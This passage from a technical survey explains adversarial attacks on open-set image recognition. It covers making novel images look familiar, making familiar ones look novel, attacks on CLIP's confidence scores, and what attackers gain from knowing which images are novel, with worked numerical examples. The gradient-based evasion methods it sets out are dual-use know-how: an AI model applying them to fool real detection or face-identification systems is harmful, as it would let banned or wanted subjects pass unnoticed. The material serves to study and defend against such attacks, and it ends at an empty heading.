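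The successful images did not come to look like their new classes either. Rozsa and colleagues measured the visual similarity between each original and its altered version on a scale where 1 means identical. With class-average targets, the mean similarity for the four unknown images ranged from 0.951 to 0.999, so the altered noise was still recognizable as noise.

These success rates understate the success of an attacker who only wants false familiarity, because each attempt had to reach one particular class. Even at the lowest rate in the table, 72.9%, the second pattern reached 729 different classes. If any familiar class would do, attacks with both kinds of target succeeded on all four images.

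But Rozsa and colleagues also made OpenMax easier to defeat by leaving out the extra probability threshold in Bendale and Boult's version and accepting the most probable class however low its probability was. In one example, OpenMax recognised a photograph of a stingray with 92.2% confidence, then classified the altered version as a "goldfish" with only 28.9%. A threshold might have rejected some of the altered images, although an attacker who knew about it could have kept altering them for more steps.

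The experiment also included no photographs of novel objects. The eight photographs it used showed familiar classes, and the attacks made them look like other familiar classes. Those attacks succeeded in 64.5% to 91.0% of attempts with generic targets and 97.2% to 100% with class averages. The results for patterns and noise show that the distance check can fail, but not how easily it fails for an animal or object outside the training set.

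### Attacks on other novel images

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, studied attacks that start from images outside the training distribution. They used 11 networks trained on three image collections, and for each training collection they took starting images from five other collections. Their attacks were also targeted, so each had to make the network predict a particular class.

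In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave unmodified outside images various labels, including "truck", "horse" and "frog", with a mean confidence of 0.53. After the attack, it classified them as "cat" with a mean confidence of 1.00. Two detectors that caught close to 85% of the unmodified outside images missed 99.8% of the altered ones in the worst case. Sehwag and colleagues also report a successful attack on a commercial content-moderation service, where they could see the output probabilities but not the network itself.

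Some of their outside images are less relevant to open-set recognition than others. For example, they count a handwritten digit as an outside image for a network trained on animals and vehicles, but a digit differs from those photographs in style as well as in class. Fort (2022) provides a closer test in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100 and the novel ones from CIFAR-10, which look alike but have different classes. The classifier was a large vision transformer, a newer kind of network than GoogLeNet. It had been trained on a much larger collection of images and then adapted to CIFAR-100.

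Fort altered 128 novel images and left the familiar ones unchanged. The attack took up to 30 steps, each using the sign of the score's gradient. When pixel values could change by at most 1/255, or one level on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the AUROC of MSP fell from 0.943 to 0.275. This limit (ε) is far smaller than the 0.04 in the example above.

Fort altered the images after enlarging them, which a real attacker may be unable to do. CIFAR photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, but the network takes images of 384 by 384, so altering the enlarged versions gave the attack 442,368 values to change instead of 3,072. The attack was much weaker when Fort altered the small originals before enlarging them. For a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, it lowered the AUROC from 0.980 to 0.931, compared with 0.413 for the attack on enlarged images. The individual steps were also smaller than one brightness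 level, so rounding to whole levels, as an ordinary image file requires, might weaken the attack further. Rozsa and colleagues avoided this problem by checking success on images with whole-number pixel values.

### Vision-language classifiers

CLIP and similar vision-language models can sort images into classes chosen after training. An operator writes a list of class names, and the model turns the image and each name into vectors, then picks the name whose vector is most similar to the image's. The similarities take the place of logits, so an attacker can compute their gradients in the same way.

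Vision-language models have probably seen pictures of most common objects in training, so "novel" needs a different meaning. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) argues that the familiar classes are now the ones the operator lists by name. If the list contains only "red fox", "badger" and "roe deer", a raccoon dog is novel even if the training data contained thousands of pictures of raccoon dogs.

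Miller and colleagues measured how well six such classifiers detect novelty without any attack. They tested each ImageNet photograph twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once without the correct one. For CLIP, the AUROC was 0.797 with the largest softmax probability and 0.722 with the largest raw similarity. They counted only correctly classified photographs as familiar, so these figures are hard to compare with those from other studies. When they set the threshold to keep 95% of the correct answers, roughly half of all accepted answers were wrong because the true class was missing from the list.

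Fort also tested CLIP, scoring each image by its largest similarity to a familiar class name minus its largest similarity to a novel class name. Changing the novel images by at most 1/255 reduced the AUROC from 0.947 to below 0.1, the worst result of any method in the study. But this score requires the names of the novel classes, which an open-set system normally doesn't have. It also lets the attacker succeed by lowering the similarity to a novel class name such as "airplane", which helps as much as raising the similarity to a familiar one.

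Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, attacked CLIP paired with MCM, a version of MSP for vision-language models that uses only the names of the familiar classes. The attacker needs to know only one of these names, and raises the image's similarity to a sentence containing it, such as "this is a photo of a fox". A second term in the objective moves the image's vector away from its starting point, which helps the attack work on models the attacker can't inspect. The altered images almost always scored above a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. However, they all started as random noise, so they are fooling images. Inkawhich and colleagues left natural photographs to future work and expected success to depend on how closely the starting image is related to the target class.

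More recent results show that CLIP's similarities are still easy to manipulate. *FoCLIP* (2025) describes a method that raises the similarity between an image and a chosen text by 27.3% on average while trying to preserve the image's appearance. In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), projected gradient descent reduced the ImageNet accuracy of three undefended versions of CLIP from 61.5–69.6% to 0.0%. Neither result measures false familiarity, because the first has no rejection threshold and in the second the correct class is always on the list.

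*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) reports that CLIP's AUROC stays fairly stable under most common kinds of image corruption. This is little evidence that CLIP would withstand an attack, because ordinary noise isn't chosen to raise a particular similarity. Miller and colleagues' procedure would allow a more direct test, in which the tester removes the correct name from the list, keeps the photographs that the system rejects, and counts how many an attacker can get accepted at each ε.

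## Making a familiar image look novel

Suppose the system correctly accepts a photograph of a red fox. A false novelty attack looks for a slightly altered version that the system flags as unknown. In the notation used for false familiarity, the attack succeeds when

$$y \in F, \qquad S(x) \ge \theta, \qquad S(x^{\text{adv}}) < \theta, \qquad \|x^{\text{adv}} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The condition S(x) ≥ θ leaves out familiar images that the system would have rejected anyway. The definition allows any class, such as "fox" or "badger", to have the largest logit after the attack, because the system withholds the class name when the score is below the threshold.

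### Misclassification and occlusion

An ordinary attack on a fox photograph lowers the probability of "fox", which the attacker can do by lowering the fox logit or raising another one. If the logits for fox, badger and deer go from 6, 3 and 1 to 2, 8 and 1, the maximum logit score (MLS) rises from 6 to 8 and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) from 0.947 to 0.997. The system now gives the wrong name but scores the animal as more familiar than before.

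Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured this effect by testing whether a low MSP could identify images attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), using changes of at most 2/255. The AUROC was 0.37, which is worse than chance, so the attacked images tended to have a higher MSP than the unattacked ones. However, an altered image may have low confidence if it has only just crossed the boundary between two classes, as Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) point out in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. An attacker who stops as soon as the label changes could therefore cause false novelty by accident.

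Occlusion also causes false novelty, but a tree in front of a fox changes the covered pixels by far more than a typical ε. In an attack, the whole fox stays visible and the attacker weakens the network's response to it.

### Why every logit has to end low

A false novelty attack on MLS must leave every logit below θ, so Enevoldsen and colleagues, like Dietterich and Guyer before them, expected it to be harder than a false familiarity attack.

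Suppose the classifier also knows wild boar, the MLS threshold is 4, and a fox photograph has logits of 5.0 for fox, 4.8 for badger, 1.0 for deer and −3.0 for boar. The attacker may change three pixel values by up to 0.04 each, and the deer and boar logits don't depend on those pixels.

| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the fox logit | 40 | −20 | 15 |
| Gradient of the badger logit | 5 | −2.5 | −20 |
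| Step that follows only the fox logit | −0.04 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| Step that lowers both logits | −0.04 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

If the attacker uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to lower the largest logit, the step uses only the fox gradient. If the logits change linearly, the fox logit falls by 0.04 × (40 + 20 + 15) = 3, to 2.0. But the badger logit rises by 0.5, to 5.3, because darkening the third value increases it. MLS therefore rises from 5.0 to 5.3, and the system accepts the fox as a badger.

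Brightening the third value works better. It lowers the fox logit only to 3.2, but it also lowers the badger logit to 3.7. All four logits are now below 4, so the system flags the fox as unknown.

An attacker can also make the image look novel by taking small steps that each lower whichever logit is largest. With the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) and a step size of 0.01, the logits after one step are 4.25 for fox and 4.925 for badger. Badger now has the largest logit, so the next step follows the badger gradient and starts to brighten the third value. After five steps the largest logit is 3.9. The problem in this example therefore comes mostly from taking a single large step in a direction that ignores the second-largest logit.

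### What each objective does when minimised

For false novelty, the attacker steps downhill on the objective instead of uphill. Enevoldsen and colleagues tested the largest logit and the 2-norm again, and added the sum of exponentials:

$$L_{\text{sum-exp}} = \sum_c e^{z_c} \qquad\qquad \nabla L_{\text{sum-exp}} = \sum_c e^{z_c}\,\nabla z_c$$

Each objective's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual logits. The attack pushes logits with positive weights down and those with negative weights up. The table gives the weights for the fox photograph, including those for log-MSP, which Enevoldsen and colleagues used only for false familiarity.

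| Objective | Fox (5.0) | Badger (4.8) | Deer (1.0) | Boar (−3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2-norm | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.13 | −0.39 |
| Sum of exponentials | 148.4 | 121.5 | 2.7 | 0.05 |
| Log-MSP | 0.456 | −0.446 | −0.010 | −0.0002 |

The 2-norm and the sum of exponentials both give the badger logit nearly as much weight as the fox logit, so in the three-pixel example both brighten the third value and make the system reject the fox.

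They treat the boar logit differently. The 2-norm is smallest when every logit is zero, so minimising it raises the boar logit from −3 towards zero. This doesn't in itself make the fox look familiar, since zero is still far below the threshold, but it can waste pixel changes that the attacker needs to lower the fox logit. Suppose brightening one pixel value raises the fox logit at a rate of 10 and the boar logit at a rate of 30. The fox term contributes 5 × 10 = 50 in favour of darkening the pixel, and the boar term contributes 3 × 30 = 90 in favour of brightening it. The attack therefore brightens the pixel, which raises the fox logit from 5 to 5.4.

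The sum of exponentials has no such turning point and keeps falling as a logit becomes more negative, which is why Enevoldsen and colleagues proposed it. With this objective, the attack darkens the same pixel and lowers the fox logit to 4.6. The objective barely pushes on the boar logit, though, because it gives that logit about 3,000 times less weight than the fox logit.

An attack on the sum of exponentials is also an attack on the energy score, which uses the log-sum-exp of the logits as a measure of familiarity. The gradient of the log-sum-exp is

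$$\nabla \log \sum_c e^{z_c} = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} \sum_c e^{z_c}\,\nabla z_c$$

This is the gradient of the sum of exponentials divided by a positive number, so each component has the same sign in both gradients and FGSM takes the same step. BIM and PGD also take the same steps when they start from the same image.

The log-sum-exp is at least as large as the largest logit, so an attacker who pushes it below θ also pushes every logit below θ. It is at most the largest logit plus log K, where K is the number of familiar classes. For the fox photograph, these bounds are 5.0 and 6.39, and the log-sum-exp is 5.61.

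Despite its flaw, the 2-norm lowered the scores most in Enevoldsen and colleagues' FGSM experiments. One possible reason is that the sum of exponentials behaves almost like the largest logit when one class is well ahead. For logits of 9, 6 and 3, the sum puts 95% of the weight on the first, while the 2-norm weights them 9:6:3 and so gives more weight to the other two.

Even so, no objective lowered the median MLS below the 1st percentile of the original test scores, whereas false familiarity attacks raised it above the 99th. This supports the view that scores are harder to lower than to raise. But an attacker only has to get the score below the threshold, which is usually above the 1st percentile. For example, if half the test images are familiar, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would reject at least 2.5% of the test set.

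### Lowering confidence without changing the class

An attacker can lower MSP without changing the top logit by raising the other logits. If the logits are 6 for fox, 3 for badger and 1 for deer, raising the badger logit to 5.9 reduces MSP from 0.947 to 0.523. The predicted class is still "fox" and MLS is still 6. A system with an MSP threshold of 0.9 now rejects the photograph, while one with an MLS threshold of 5 accepts it.

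Too large a step can raise MSP by making the model confident in a different class. In the three-pixel example, an FGSM step that minimises log-MSP gives logits of 2.0 for fox and 5.3 for badger. Badger overtakes fox by a wide margin, so MSP rises from 0.54 to 0.95. Several researchers have avoided this problem by requiring the predicted class to stay the same. Their attacks cause false novelty in systems that reject low-confidence images, although most of the researchers wanted to disrupt confidence estimates in general and did not test novel classes.

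Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, ACE, lowers the model's confidence in correctly classified images and raises it in misclassified ones. It takes one step of size ε using the sign of the confidence gradient. If the step changes the predicted class, ACE halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the class, it leaves the image unchanged. The changes can be very small because the image never has to cross into another class.

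Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. With white-box access to a ResNet-50 network and an ε of 0.005, the average change ACE used was about 0.002, and accuracy stayed at 76.01%. To measure the damage, they calculated the error rate among accepted answers for every share of answers a user might accept, starting with the most confident, and then averaged these rates. The average rose from 7.0% to 55.5%. With another network, EfficientNetB0, almost all of the 20% most confident answers were wrong.

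These figures combine both directions of attack, so they don't show how many correctly classified images would fall below a fixed threshold. ACE also requires the true class of each image, or a good guess from another classifier.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested the downward direction separately. Their underconfidence attack minimises the gap between the predicted class k and its closest rival:

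$$p_k - \max_{j \ne k} p_j$$

Their main version doesn't need gradients. It proposes a change to the image, queries the network, and keeps the change if the gap shrinks and the predicted class stays the same. The table shows average confidence before and after the attack for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). Caltech-101 contains photographs of objects, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs.

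| Images | Network | Confidence before | Confidence after | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.916 | 0.465 | 74 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT | 0.882 | 0.404 | 119 |
| Caltech-101 | ResNet-50 | 0.936 | 0.605 | 334 |
| Caltech-101 | ViT | 0.825 | 0.536 | 326 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-50 | 0.980 | 0.591 | 198 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 0.922 | 0.498 | 170 |

Most of the averages end up near one half, which makes sense for an objective that reaches its minimum when two classes tie.

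Obadinma and colleagues also found that confidence is easier to lower than to raise, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about logits. They selected images with about 90% confidence and tried to shift that confidence by 10 percentage points in each direction. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, lowering it took 8.5 queries on average and raising it took 36.5. For the vision transformer, lowering took 20 and raising took 884. Lowering also took fewer queries on the other two image collections.

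Part of the reason is the shape of the softmax function. If the predicted class has probability p, its lead over the log-sum-exp of the other logits is log(p/(1 − p)). Going from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces this lead by 0.81, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it by 2.40. The comparison also used images from familiar classes in both directions, whereas a false familiarity attack starts from novel images, which often have lower confidence. It therefore shows that the supposed difficulty depends on the score, but not that false novelty is easier overall.

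Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, defined an underconfidence attack that doesn't need the true class, but they only tested its opposite, the overconfidence attack. In a follow-up, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, implemented it by pushing the network's output towards equal probabilities for all K classes. They dropped the requirement to keep the predicted class. Their loss, rewritten in terms of the logits, is

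$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \log p_c = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_c z_c$$

Minimising this loss lowers the log-sum-exp but raises the average logit. The loss is smallest when all the logits are equal, whatever their size. If there were four logits, all equal to 6, the MSP would be 0.25 but the MLS would be 6, so a perfect attack on MSP could still fail against MLS.

They tested 23 networks that had been trained on attacked images to make them more robust. PGD ran for 150 steps, with an ε of 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 networks. For four of these networks, the attack split the images into two groups. One group stayed at an entropy of about 0.1, meaning that nearly all the probability was on one class, while the other rose to about 1.6, roughly what an even split between five classes would give. Some familiar images therefore resisted the attack, though this may be due to the special training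 and may not hold for ordinary networks.

Later researchers have also required the predicted class to stay the same. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) gives the name *Inverse Adversarial Attack* to noise that minimises the highest confidence while the prediction remains correct. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter condition to models that answer questions about images. They used PGD with an ε of 8/255 and accepted an altered image only if every character of the model's full answer stayed the same.

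Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested four models on three sets of questions, with seven ways of measuring confidence. The AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, not familiar images from novel ones. Its median was between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack. When the attacker knew which answers were correct, it fell to 0.09 or lower in all 12 combinations of model and question set. Without that knowledge, the attacker lowered high confidence and raised low confidence, which brought the AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two measures tested this way. About 62% of the effect remained when they also limited how far the probabilities of alternative words could move. Like ACE, this attack can raise or lower confidence, and it shows that a system's confidence in a correct answer can fall without the answer changing.

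Monitoring accuracy won't reveal such attacks, as Galil and El-Yaniv point out, and detectors of altered images may miss them too. On CIFAR-100, one detector that Obadinma and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.901 against an ordinary attack but 0.542 against the underconfidence version.

### What false alarms cost

Many systems send uncertain cases to a person, so false novelty creates unnecessary work. Ledda and colleagues (2023) describe a doctor who spends extra time on tumour images marked as uncertain. Their follow-up describes an attacker with no medical knowledge who raises the uncertainty of every patient's data until unnecessary further analysis overloads the hospital. Both cases are hypothetical, and neither paper measures the extra workload in a real hospital.

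Other systems refuse to act when they don't recognise the input. If a face identification system controls a door, false novelty can lock out an employee whose face is on file. If the same software searches for people on a watchlist, false novelty lets a wanted person pass unnoticed. Whoever runs the system can also cause refusals. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that suitable network parameters can lower confidence for a chosen group of inputs while keeping the label correct and the inputs unchanged. A refusal caused this way could look like ordinary uncertainty.

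False alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. Suppose a wildlife project collects 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show novel animals. The system flags 80 of these, along with 500 photographs of familiar animals, so about one alert in seven is genuine. If an attacker adds 2,000 false alarms, only about one in 32 is genuine, even though the system still catches the same 80 novel animals. Ledda and colleagues classify the underconfidence attack as a threat to availability because operators may start to disregard the system's output altogether.

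## What an attacker gains from knowing which images are novel

False familiarity requires an image from a novel class, and false novelty requires one from a familiar class. To tell which attack applies to an image, an attacker needs its set label, a single bit that records whether the image's true class is familiar or novel. Someone who intercepts photographs from a wildlife camera may lack this label because they may not know which photographs show raccoon dogs and which show foxes.

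### Informed and uninformed attackers

Enevoldsen and colleagues call an attack informed if the attacker knows whether each image is familiar or novel, and uninformed otherwise. An informed attacker can raise the familiarity scores of novel images, lower those of familiar images, or do both. An uninformed attacker chooses one direction and pushes every image's score that way.

For a single step that uses the familiarity score S as its objective, the difference comes down to a sign d(x):

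$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, d(x)\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left[\nabla_x S(x)\right]$$

To cause both kinds of error, an informed attacker sets d(x) to +1 for novel images and −1 for familiar ones. To cause only one kind, the attacker sets d(x) to 0 for the other group of images, which leaves them unchanged. An uninformed attacker uses the same d for every image but still computes a separate gradient for each, so images of a fox and a raccoon dog receive different pixel changes.

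Enevoldsen and colleagues cite *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) for these terms, but that paper uses them to describe what an attacker knows about network traffic, not about set labels. It studies a detector of unusual traffic in a computer network. While the detector is learning what normal traffic looks like, the attacker adds junk traffic, called chaff, so that the detector later misses an attempt to overload a service. An uninformed attacker knows nothing about the existing traffic and adds chaff at random. A locally informed attacker knows the volume on the link where the chaff enters, and a globally informed one knows the volume on every link, including future volumes. Informed attackers use this knowledge to decide how much chaff to add and when. By increasing average traffic by 10%, a locally informed attacker raised the share of missed overload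 attempts from 3.67% to 28%.

The closest thing to a set label in that paper is a limit on which class of data the attacker can alter. Outsiders can usually create only malicious data, while an insider might also alter harmless data. A spammer can write spam but can't alter the recipient's other mail. An informed attacker may face the same limit in image recognition. A smuggler who photographs a banned species knows the image is novel to the classifier, but has no access to anyone else's photographs.

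### Other kinds of knowledge

An attacker can have the set label without knowing anything about the network, or have full access to the network without the set label.

| What the attacker knows | What it is useful for | Does it give the set label? |
|---|---|---|
| Network parameters | Computing logits and gradients | No, but they allow a guess |
| True class | Pushing the image away from the correct answer | Only with the list of familiar classes |
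| Scoring rule | Choosing an objective | No |
| Threshold | Knowing when an altered image has crossed it | No |
| Set label | Choosing whether to raise or lower the score | Yes |

An attacker can know that an animal is a raccoon dog without knowing whether the classifier has a raccoon dog class. An attacker may also be sure that an animal is not a fox, badger or deer without knowing what it is, which is enough for a false familiarity attack because the objective doesn't depend on the true class. Knowing the scoring rule can matter just as much, as it did when Rozsa and colleagues used OpenMax's class averages to attack it.

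In *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) sort an attacker's knowledge into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and any defences. A scoring rule and its threshold fit best under defences, where they distinguish attackers who know a defence and its settings from those who know only the method. None of the 83 papers they gathered gave the attacker any knowledge of a defence. The true label of the starting image is in none of the four categories, but in their formal version of an attack, the attacker receives it with the image.

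Similarly, tests of out-of-distribution detectors often give the attacker the set label. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020), the attack pushes familiar images towards equal class probabilities and outside images towards high confidence. The attack algorithm in *HALO* (2025) takes the direction of the push as an input, and in *RODEO* (2025) the direction depends on whether the image is an outlier. All of these attackers are informed, but the term isn't needed in these tests because they include no uninformed attacker for comparison.

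The direction of an attack depends on the attacker's goal as well as the set label. The attack in *TriScore* (2026) alters only familiar images, but it tries to make them look *more* familiar. It uses each image's true class to force a wrong answer and pushes the image towards the region that the detector accepts, to make the system mistake a fox for a badger, for example, without flagging it as novel.

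Huang and colleagues advise defenders to assume that an attacker knows the learning algorithm, because a system shouldn't depend on secrets that may leak. They consider it more reasonable to assume that some of the data stays private. The set label differs from both the algorithm and the data because even the operator doesn't have it. A stolen copy of the system would contain the parameters, the scoring rule and the threshold, but not the set labels of future photographs, which the system has to estimate.

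### Who has the set label

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes two ways to attack a digital image. The attacker may supply the image, and so can pick one whose class they know. Or they may intercept an image on its way from an honest sender to the classifier, and so may not know its class. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis point out that researchers nevertheless assume the attacker knows the true class. An attacker who doesn't know it can still change the classifier's answer, but may turn a wrong answer into a right one. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis expect this to happen fairly often when the classifier makes many mistakes.

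A smuggler who submits a photograph of their own animal usually knows whether the image is novel to the system, provided they know which species it covers, but someone who tampers with a shared camera feed usually doesn't know which images are novel.

In face identification, the familiar classes are the people on file. An attacker who isn't on file may try to pass as someone who is (false familiarity), and one who is on file may try to avoid a match (false novelty). Employees generally know whether their employer has enrolled them in a door system. Wanted people may not know whether they are on a watchlist, but they don't need to, because lowering their match score helps if their photograph is on file and does no harm if it isn't.

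*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats the attacker's knowledge of the system separately from the attacker's goal. The attacker may know the network's training data, its architecture, both or neither. The goal is to be mistaken either for anyone else ("dodging") or for a particular person ("impersonation"). In every case the attacker knows whose face is in the photograph.

Their open-set tests covered verification, in which the system compares a face with one stored photograph. This is like identification with only one person on file, so dodging is equivalent to false novelty. In one test, the attacker had the set label but no access to the target network and no knowledge of its training data or architecture, and so prepared the changes on other networks. Against the VGGFace system, digitally added glasses frames with a calculated pattern avoided a match in 79% of cases, and small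 changes to the whole image did so in 26%. The impersonation tests are less relevant to false familiarity, because an intruder who only wants to get through a door can usually pass as anyone on file.

Tong and colleagues also show why a single fixed change to a camera feed is a weak attack. In their dodging tests on closed-set systems, small changes to the whole image succeeded against VGGFace in 94% of cases when each photograph had its own change, but in only 15% when 20 photographs shared one. The success rate of a calculated colour pattern on a face mask fell less, from 100% to 56%. The attacker always knew the identities in the batch, so missing labels can't explain the drop. Someone who sticks a patterned film over a camera lens doesn't know who will walk past and can't fit the change to each face.

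### Eight images and one threshold

How much an attacker gains from knowing which images are novel depends on whether the attack damages the order of the scores or the decisions at a threshold. In an invented example, four familiar images score 14, 12, 10 and 7, four novel images score 11, 8, 6 and 5, and the threshold is 9.5. Before any attack, the system makes two mistakes, flagging the familiar image at 7 and accepting the novel image at 11. A familiar image outscores a novel one in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81.

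Suppose one attack raises any image's score by 7.5, and another lowers a familiar image's score by 5.5 but a novel image's by only 2.2. This difference simplifies a pattern that Enevoldsen and colleagues observed, and it fits the familiarity hypothesis because a novel image has fewer familiar features to suppress.

| Attack | Set labels needed? | AUROC | Novel images accepted | Familiar images flagged |
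|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.81 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Raise all images | No | 0.81 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Lower all images | No | 0.50 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Raise only novel images | Yes | 0.13 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Lower only familiar images | Yes | 0.31 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Raise novel and lower familiar images | Yes | 0 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Raising every score by 7.5 leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged, but the lowest novel score is now 12.5, so the system accepts all four novel images.

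Lowering every score does change the order, because familiar images lose 3.3 more than novel ones. The familiar scores become 8.5, 6.5, 4.5 and 1.5, and the novel scores become 8.8, 5.8, 3.8 and 2.8. The familiar image now has the higher score in only 8 of the 16 pairs, which is no better than chance. The system also flags every image as unknown.

An attacker who knows which images are novel can reduce the AUROC to 0.13 by raising only their scores, because the familiar images' scores stay the same. If the attacker also lowers the familiar scores, every novel image scores higher than every familiar one.

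At the fixed threshold, though, raising only the novel images' scores lets through the same four images as raising every score. This would hold for other numbers too, because the system compares each score with the threshold separately. Changing a fox photograph's score doesn't affect whether a raccoon dog gets through. Since both attackers treat the novel images the same way, they cause the same number of missed novelties. For the same reason, knowing the set label doesn't increase the number of false alarms an attacker can cause by lowering scores.

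At a fixed threshold, knowing the set labels lets an attacker cause both kinds of error at once. Without them, an attacker who raises every score also corrects the false alarm on the familiar image at 7, and one who lowers every score also corrects the mistake on the novel image at 11. Either attack leaves four of the eight decisions wrong, whereas an attacker with the set labels can make all eight wrong. An informed attacker who wants only one kind of error also has fewer images to alter, which may make the attack harder to notice.

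The order of the scores matters more when the threshold isn't fixed. Suppose an ecologist has time to check only the four lowest-scoring images, and three of these are novel before the attack. If the attacker raises every score, the same four images still score lowest and the ecologist finds the same three novel ones. If the attacker raises only the novel scores, the four lowest are 12.5, 12, 10 and 7, and only the image scoring 12.5 is novel. Knowing the set label therefore lets the attacker increase the number of missed novel images from one to three.

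Recalibration has a similar effect. If an operator noticed that all scores had gone up by 7.5 and moved the threshold from 9.5 to 17, the decisions would be the same as before the attack. This wouldn't work against an attack on the novel images alone, because a threshold high enough to reject all four novel images would have to be above 18.5, which would also reject every familiar image.

### Guessing the set label from the score

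An attacker with white-box access can compute the familiarity score, which is itself an estimate of the set label. They can therefore treat an image as familiar if the system accepts it and as novel if the system rejects it:

$$d(x) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } S(x) \ge \theta \\ +1 & \text{if } S(x) < \theta \end{cases}$$

In the eight-image example, this attacker lowers the familiar images at 14, 12 and 10 and raises the novel images at 8, 6 and 5, just as an informed attacker would. The guess is wrong for the other two. The familiar image at 7 rises to 14.5 and the novel image at 11 falls to 8.8. The full results are

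- familiar images: 8.5, 6.5, 4.5 and 14.5
- novel images: 8.8, 15.5, 13.5 and 12.5

A familiar image now scores higher than a novel one in only 3 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.19. The uninformed attacks in the table leave it at 0.50 and 0.81, and an informed attacker who only lowers the scores of familiar images leaves it at 0.31.

Six of the eight decisions are now wrong. The other two were wrong before the attack and are now right, which is the problem Miller, Xiang and Kesidis described. If every altered image crosses the threshold, this attack reverses every decision, so an error rate of r becomes 1 − r. Here it rises from 25% to 75%. The attacker's guess is correct whenever the system is correct, so a more accurate system gives the attacker more accurate set labels. If the system made no mistakes, the attacker would gain nothing from knowing which images are novel.

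The attacker can also leave doubtful cases alone. If they change only the scores above 11 or below 7, the familiar scores become 8.5, 6.5, 10 and 7, and the novel scores become 11, 8, 13.5 and 12.5. The AUROC falls to 0.13 and six decisions are still wrong, although the attacker has altered only four images. These cut-offs suit this example, but in general an attacker gains little by reversing decisions that were probably already wrong.

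An attacker doesn't always need the system's own threshold to guess which images are novel. With all eight images, they could split them at the median score of 9 and make the same guesses. That would work less well if only a few images were novel, because the lower half would then include many familiar images. An attacker without white-box access could instead send the original image to the system and see whether it returns "unknown", but they would then need another way to compute the change, for example on a substitute network.

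A similar substitution is common in closed-set research. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) recommends using the network's most likely label instead of the true label when constructing one-step attacks, to avoid a problem called label leaking. A network trained on attacked images learned to recognise traces of the true label in the perturbation, and became more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. Informed open-set attacks might leak in the same way, because the direction of the change depends on the set label. A detector trained on such images could learn to recognise the direction instead of novelty.

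### Missing information or a restricted strategy

Enevoldsen and colleagues define an uninformed attacker as one who doesn't know which images are novel, but their experiments also restrict what the attacker does. The attacker has the network's parameters and computes a gradient for each image, which involves computing the logits. The largest logit is the MLS, so the attacker already has a good estimate of whether each image is novel but doesn't use it. In these experiments, "uninformed" therefore describes the attacker's strategy, which is to push every image's score in the same direction.

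The word "uninformed" fits the person with the patterned film better. They choose one change before the images exist, so they can't calculate any scores or treat a fox differently from a raccoon dog. But the uninformed experiments don't represent this person well either, because each image in those experiments gets its own perturbation. The face recognition results suggest that a shared change may do much less damage.

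The uninformed results measure what happens when all scores move in the same direction, and are not a limit on what an attacker without set labels could achieve. The informed attacker is a better basis for that limit, because an attacker with the labels could always ignore them and guess. Research on sensor networks uses a similar worst case. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014) discusses earlier studies in which compromised sensors send false reports about whether something is present. Those studies assumed that the sensors had the correct answer, which is unrealistic but gives a bound on the damage.

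Enevoldsen and colleagues did not test how close guessing comes to that bound for novel images, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. The nearest comparison is with Khanmohammadi and colleagues' attacks on a model's confidence in its answers, which did less damage when the attacker didn't know which answers were correct.

A direct test would need only a small change to Enevoldsen and colleagues' experiment. The attacker would decide whether to raise or lower each image's MLS based on its unaltered value, using the same network, images and ε as the other attackers. The results should include the AUROC, as well as the missed novelties and false alarms at a threshold fixed in advance.

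## Measured success of informed and uninformed attacks

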